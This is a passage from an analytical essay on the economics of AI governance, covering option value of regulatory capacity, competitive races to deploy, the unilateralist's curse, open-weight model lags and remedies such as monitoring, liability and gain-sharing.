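- AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
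- A technology with such military importance will inevitably require some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

A web version of the essay by Winter and Bullock adds that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The case for building capacity doesn't depend on this assumption, because capacity is worth more if the risks are greater, but the advice to avoid heavy rules in the meantime probably does depend on it.

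The proposed measures include reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, model evaluations and better security at AI companies. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, which is close to a mothballed team. They would spend almost without limit on such measures because they think even a 5 percent chance of improving so large a transition justifies the money. That test is too generous, because nearly any measure would pass it. Governments would also still have to choose among measures, because experts and political attention are scarce.

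Winter and Bullock worry that officials who have a power may start seeing reasons to use it. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list because governments can abuse them. The expected harm from abuse should be counted as part of the upkeep. In the example of the testing team, a 2 percent yearly chance of misuse that did harm of 50 would raise the upkeep from 1 to 2, and the government should then keep the team only if p exceeded 2 percent instead of 1. Supervision may also not be enough to preserve expertise. A reader of AI Frontiers, which published Bullock's short version of the essay, pointed to a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 that lets the president dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, and doubted that the agency could still build an expert staff.

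Another reader objected that the strategy assumes governments will know when to use their option. If the government in the example recognised the need in time in only a quarter of cases, p would have to exceed 4 percent to justify keeping the team. Winter and Bullock favour rules that take effect automatically when a specified event occurs. Such rules would help if someone could specify the right event, but *The Closing Window* warns that nobody can tell before training what a system will be able to do, or reliably measure whether it could drive dangerous AI development by itself. Scher and colleagues conclude from similar doubts that governments should set strict limits early.

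The same reader feared that harm might come through a million small automated decisions, none serious enough to attract attention. For example, an interest rate that is 0.4 percentage points too high costs someone who borrows $10,000 only $40 a year. Hardly anyone would sue over that, but a million such loans would cost borrowers $40 million a year. Incident reports and whistleblowers might never reveal the overcharge. To find it, a regulator would have to compare the outcomes of many decisions, which it can do only if companies keep records. A third reader made this point about evidence in general. Records may be the cheapest capacity to maintain, and companies can't recreate them after deleting them.

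In a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Gibson and Tang apply option reasoning to AI regulation itself, treating it as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They want regulators to monitor the effects and reopen decisions when new evidence arrives. Unlike Winter and Bullock, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution now because the possible harm is so large.

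The option to abandon a rule can justify passing it. Suppose a rule has an even chance of bringing a net benefit of 4 or a net loss of 5, spread evenly over ten years. If the rule is permanent, its expected value is −0.5. If a review after one year shows whether the rule is beneficial or harmful, and legislators repeal a harmful rule at once, the loss falls to 0.5 and the expected value rises to 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. This higher value depends on having people who can carry out the review and legislators who will act on it.

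## When a rival can act first

A government that keeps evaluators and legal powers ready can still lose the chance to use them. While it tests one developer's model, another developer, perhaps abroad, may publish the weights of an equivalent one. The calculations so far omit this possibility because they include only one decision-maker.

Suppose that in the release example a rival publishes an equivalent model during the year with probability r, before anyone has tested it. Society then gets the average result of an untested release a year late, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If no rival acts, waiting is worth 7.2 as before. On average it is worth

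(1 − r) × 7.2 + r × 1.8 = 7.2 − 5.4r.

QOV therefore falls from 5.4 to 5.4(1 − r). Releasing the model today is worth 2, but waiting in vain loses only 0.2, so society should still wait as long as r is below about 0.96.

A firm would give up waiting at a much lower r. For a firm that bears all the harm of its own release but earns nothing if a rival beats it, waiting is worth 7.2(1 − r), so it waits only while r is below about 0.72. If it bears only a third of the harm, releasing today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and it waits only while r is below about 0.17.

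Two separate factors make the firm less willing to wait. It loses its exclusive position if a rival goes first, and other people bear some of the harm from its own release. The table gives the highest r at which the firm would wait, with and without each factor. A firm that "shares in a rival's release" gets the same benefits and bears the same harm whoever publishes.

| | Bears all the harm | Bears a third of the harm |
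|---|---|---|
| Shares in a rival's release | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Earns nothing if beaten | 0.72 | 0.17 |

With either cause alone, the firm would wait even if it had a 60 percent chance of being beaten, but with both, it would release untested rather than accept a 20 percent chance. Because the firm escapes part of the harm, an untested release looks attractive, and the fear of being beaten then makes it reluctant to delay at all.

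### How preemption uses up option value

Economists studied the first cause long before AI. In the standard real-options model, a lone investor may wait until a project is worth twice its cost. But if two firms have the same opportunity and the first to invest gets everything, each can gain by investing before the other, which is called preemption. If the project costs 1 and one firm plans to invest when it is worth 2, the other can invest at 1.9. The first firm can then plan to invest at 1.8, and so on, until the project is worth barely more than its cost and the option to wait is worth nothing. The undercutting stops earlier if coming second is worth something. If second place is worth 0.25, for example, neither firm gains by investing before the project is worth 1.25.

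Rivals may all delay investing if a technology is uncertain enough, according to a 2002 result by the economist Helen Weeds that Tan (2026) recounts in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the current draft of *The Suicide Region*. In the literature on this kind of rivalry, a firm that invests too early loses at most what it spent. Tan asks what happens when investing too early could ruin everyone.

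### Does shared ruin deter anyone?

Tan's model has two players, such as the United States and China, who can each deploy artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise, both players lose D. The payoffs from going first (L) and second (F) are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

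The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether a player prefers to go first. If π is 0.8, D is 30, I is 4, V is 10 and the winner takes everything, going first is worth 8 − 6 − 4 = −2 and going second is worth −6. Each player would rather go first, although both expect a net loss.

With these numbers, going first is better than going second once V exceeds 5, but it brings an expected gain only when V exceeds 12.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V exceeded 20. If D doubles, the threshold for going first stays at 5, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. It does widen the suicide region, whose upper limit rises to 20, and the planner's threshold rises to 35.

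It can also speed up the race if each player thinks its own safety work is better. A player who believes that its AI would be safe with probability 0.8, and its rival's with probability 0.7, thinks going first would reduce the expected loss by a tenth of D. If D is 30, this lowers the V at which the player would deploy from 5 to 1.25. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and concludes that a limited disaster, which many people hope would be a warning, would not stop the race by itself.

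The comparison leaves out the case in which neither player deploys and both get zero. Tan defends this by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the other player does not. The release example shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Suppose that a firm earns nothing if beaten and suffers the full harm of a bad release whoever causes it. It waits while r is below about 0.41. Doubling the harm to 60 raises that threshold to about 0.62, so greater harm makes the firm more willing to wait. The size of the harm stops affecting the decision, apart from the effect of a year's delay, only when r reaches 1 and the rival is certain to act.

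Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from a different assumption and find that greater risk shortens the race. In their model, two firms each develop a technology, and each earns more as its own improves and less as its rival's does. The more advanced the leading firm's technology is, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Either firm can stop permanently. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and both keep earning.

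A firm that is level with its rival compares the percentage gain in profits from its next step with the risk of disaster. If the step would raise profits by 3 percent and carries a 2 percent risk, the firm takes it. Once the risk passes 3 percent, the firm wants to stop, provided its rival stops too. The rival will, because it sees the stop and faces much the same comparison. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the risk starts at a rate of 0.2 per period and keeps growing, and both firms stop within about 3.5 periods. If the risk starts at 0.4, they stop within about 1.7 periods.

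The models give different results because holding back has different effects in each. In Tan's model, a player who holds back only loses the prize to a rival who will run the same risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's, holding back leads the rival to stop as well, and the firm that stops first still has a business. Tan's assumptions fit a race that one side can win outright, while Fudenberg and Koh's fit companies that can all keep selling what they have already built.

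Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result holds only if whichever firm stops first expects its rival to notice. If the rival would take long enough to find out, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though both would rather stop together.

The firms must also trust each other to be rational. In the paper's main numerical illustration, when news of a stop takes an average of two periods to arrive, the race always ends in disaster if each firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. That threshold is low because the illustration assumes a 63 percent risk of disaster per period, which makes stopping attractive even to a firm with little trust in its rival. At a risk of 45 percent per period, the threshold rises to about 38 percent. Faster news doesn't always help, because it also makes firms more willing to keep racing until a rival's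 stop is confirmed.

Finally, stopping must end the danger. If the risk stays for as long as the technology exists, a firm considers only how much its next step would add. Suppose the step adds one percentage point of yearly risk and the discount rate is 10 percent. The step lowers the firm's value by about 10 percent if there was no risk before, but by only about 5 percent if the yearly risk was already 10 percent, because the firm has less left to lose. A step that raises profits by 7 percent is worth taking only in the more dangerous world, so higher risk prolongs the race, as it can in Tan's model.

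### How much each cause contributes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two causes in the scenario from the earlier work on pauses. In that scenario, full speed means 18 months of very fast progress and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Three equal companies each put half their computing power into making models more capable. If a common rule set one pace in their joint interest, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

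If speed no longer helped a company win the market, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If each company instead counted all the harm its own research adds, but still competed for the market, the risk would fall to 33 percent. As in the release example, removing either cause greatly reduces the risk because the two reinforce each other. The share of the problem attributed to each cause therefore depends on which is removed first.

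Gan set the strength of commercial rivalry so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. That choice largely determines the result, so these figures are not evidence that rivalry is the main cause. When the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, rivalry accounts for less than half of the excess risk on average.

A more robust finding is that one company achieves little by slowing down alone. If it adopts the pace the common rule would set, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound every company.

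### The most optimistic developer decides

A group can release too much even when its members aren't racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their judgment. If any of them can act alone, the one with the highest estimate of the action's value decides for the rest. By the late 1970s, for instance, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine worked it out and published it because they believed the secrecy was harmful.

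If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an act would do 1 unit of harm, and people's estimates of its value are typically off by about 1 unit. One person deciding alone would go ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 50 percent.

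The curse can cancel the value of testing. Suppose that five developers hold equivalent models, and each runs its own test, which catches half of all harmful models and never raises a false alarm. Each publishes if its own test finds nothing. A harmful model then gets out unless all five tests catch it, which happens only 3 percent of the time. Waiting a year for the tests is worth

0.9 × (8 − 6 × 0.97) ≈ 1.97,

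slightly less than the 2 from releasing today. With a single developer, waiting for the same test would be worth 4.5. If the five pooled their results and published only when every test was clean, it would be worth about 7.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less likely to do so. They can share their evidence, defer to the group, or consider what it would mean if everyone else had decided against acting. In one example, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimated benefit. If two people could each act but can't communicate, each should act only if they estimate a benefit of at least 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

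Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues also discuss, because the most pessimistic developer then decides. If each of the five tests wrongly flagged one benign model in twenty, pooling them this way would block 23 percent of benign models. The remedy also assumes that the developers know of one another and want the common good. A developer who expects to profit from going first has no reason to conform.

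### How long holding back preserves the choice

How much a rival matters depends on how soon one is likely to appear. For open weights, the best available measure is how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap was wider in some areas, such as cyber capabilities, where *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, includes an October estimate of six to seven months. That is within the range of four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in July.

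Scores on public benchmarks may understate the gap, since developers can train models to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

To apply these gaps to the release example, suppose an equivalent open model arrives at a random time, with an average wait equal to the gap.

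| Average wait for an equivalent open model | Chance that it arrives within a year | Value to society of a one-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 95% | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 86% | 2.5 |
| 9 months | 74% | 3.2 |

Releasing today is worth 2, so waiting a year is still better for society, though only slightly if the gap is four months. A firm that earns nothing if a rival releases first would release immediately in all three cases, even if it bore all the harm.

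A quicker test changes this more than a somewhat longer lead does. If the gap is six months and the same test takes one month, a rival has a 15 percent chance of acting first, and waiting is worth about 7.0 to society. Even the firm that bears a third of the harm would then wait. If a review of whether to release open weights takes longer than the gap, someone else will probably have made that choice before the review ends.

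The gap is only a rough guide to r because it measures how long open models take to match closed ones that customers can already use, and sometimes copy. A model its developer keeps entirely private might take longer to match.

Some dangerous abilities are already widely available. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, could attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It produced working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Withholding a stronger model can't take that ability away, but it may give software makers a few more months to prepare for worse attacks.

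### What could restore the value of waiting

Many people in the industry say they would wait if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh report.

On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) committed to internal safety controls and outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. In Gan's model, if every company raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the companies would also race faster. With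 a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4 percent. Such a rule might conflict with competition law, and some lawyers have doubts even about the regular meetings the accord provides for.

Between countries, an agreement also needs monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* works through an example in which a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each side and an open race is worth 1, while a secret advance that nobody catches in time is worth 3.2. Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat. A 32 percent chance of catching one in time makes cheating no better than complying, because

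0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

But as growing computing power speeds up any secret project, inspectors have to look harder. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it were twice as expensive, neither side would sign. At the original cost, the agreement also never starts if the trailing country has as much computing power as the leader.

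Nobody has measured these payoffs, and a government that feared a decisive defeat would be unlikely to accept a 68 percent chance that a secret advance succeeds. Some of the monitoring technology doesn't exist yet. Tan adds that good monitoring could trigger a last-minute sprint if the trailing country learned from it that its rival was about to win. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite when firms trust each other and see immediately when any of them stops, again because a firm in their model can stop without losing everything.

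Liability addresses harm to others. Tan calculates that a developer would wait as long as society wants if a catastrophe cost it 2D on top of its own loss, or 60 in the example. Tan concedes that no company or state could post collateral for the end of the world, and that nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes taking a deposit before deployment and keeping it if the developer deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

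That design differs from the formula because an uncertified developer is sure to lose the deposit. The deposit would therefore need to be only 12, which equals the average loss from a 20 percent chance of losing 60. But a developer with a certificate would risk nothing, so the scheme would depend entirely on the certifier. A player who expected to dominate the world might also be willing to lose the deposit.

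Sharing the gains addresses the fear of being beaten. Under Tan's formula, the winner in the example must give up 37.5 percent of the prize. Going first is then worthwhile only when V exceeds 20, which is also society's threshold. An equal split would go too far, because whoever went first would bear the cost and gain no advantage, so each player would want the other to go first even with a safe AI. Tan accepts some excess caution as a margin for error. Enforcement is a harder problem, because Tan's case for a race assumes that the winner gains overwhelming power, and such a winner could refuse to share.

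Gan shows that companies would also slow down to the common pace if they all published their findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each company's work would raise the risk for every company, including itself. But real companies publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

The last remedy is a large lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that a leader can pause for longer than the length of its lead before being caught, because a follower that learns mostly from the leader slows down once the leader stops. A country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused, and nearly 15 if better security halves the rate at which ideas leak. If the leader uses those 12 months for safety research, the global risk of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent, almost as far as if both countries had paused.

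This is much more encouraging than what one company could achieve among equals, but it depends on the size of the lead and on assuming that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes. A follower that relied on its own research and had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Having a lead also doesn't make a country or firm count the harm to others. Even with no rival, the firm that bears a third of the harm would skip any test that catches fewer than a third of harmful models, while society would wait for one that catches 4 percent of them.
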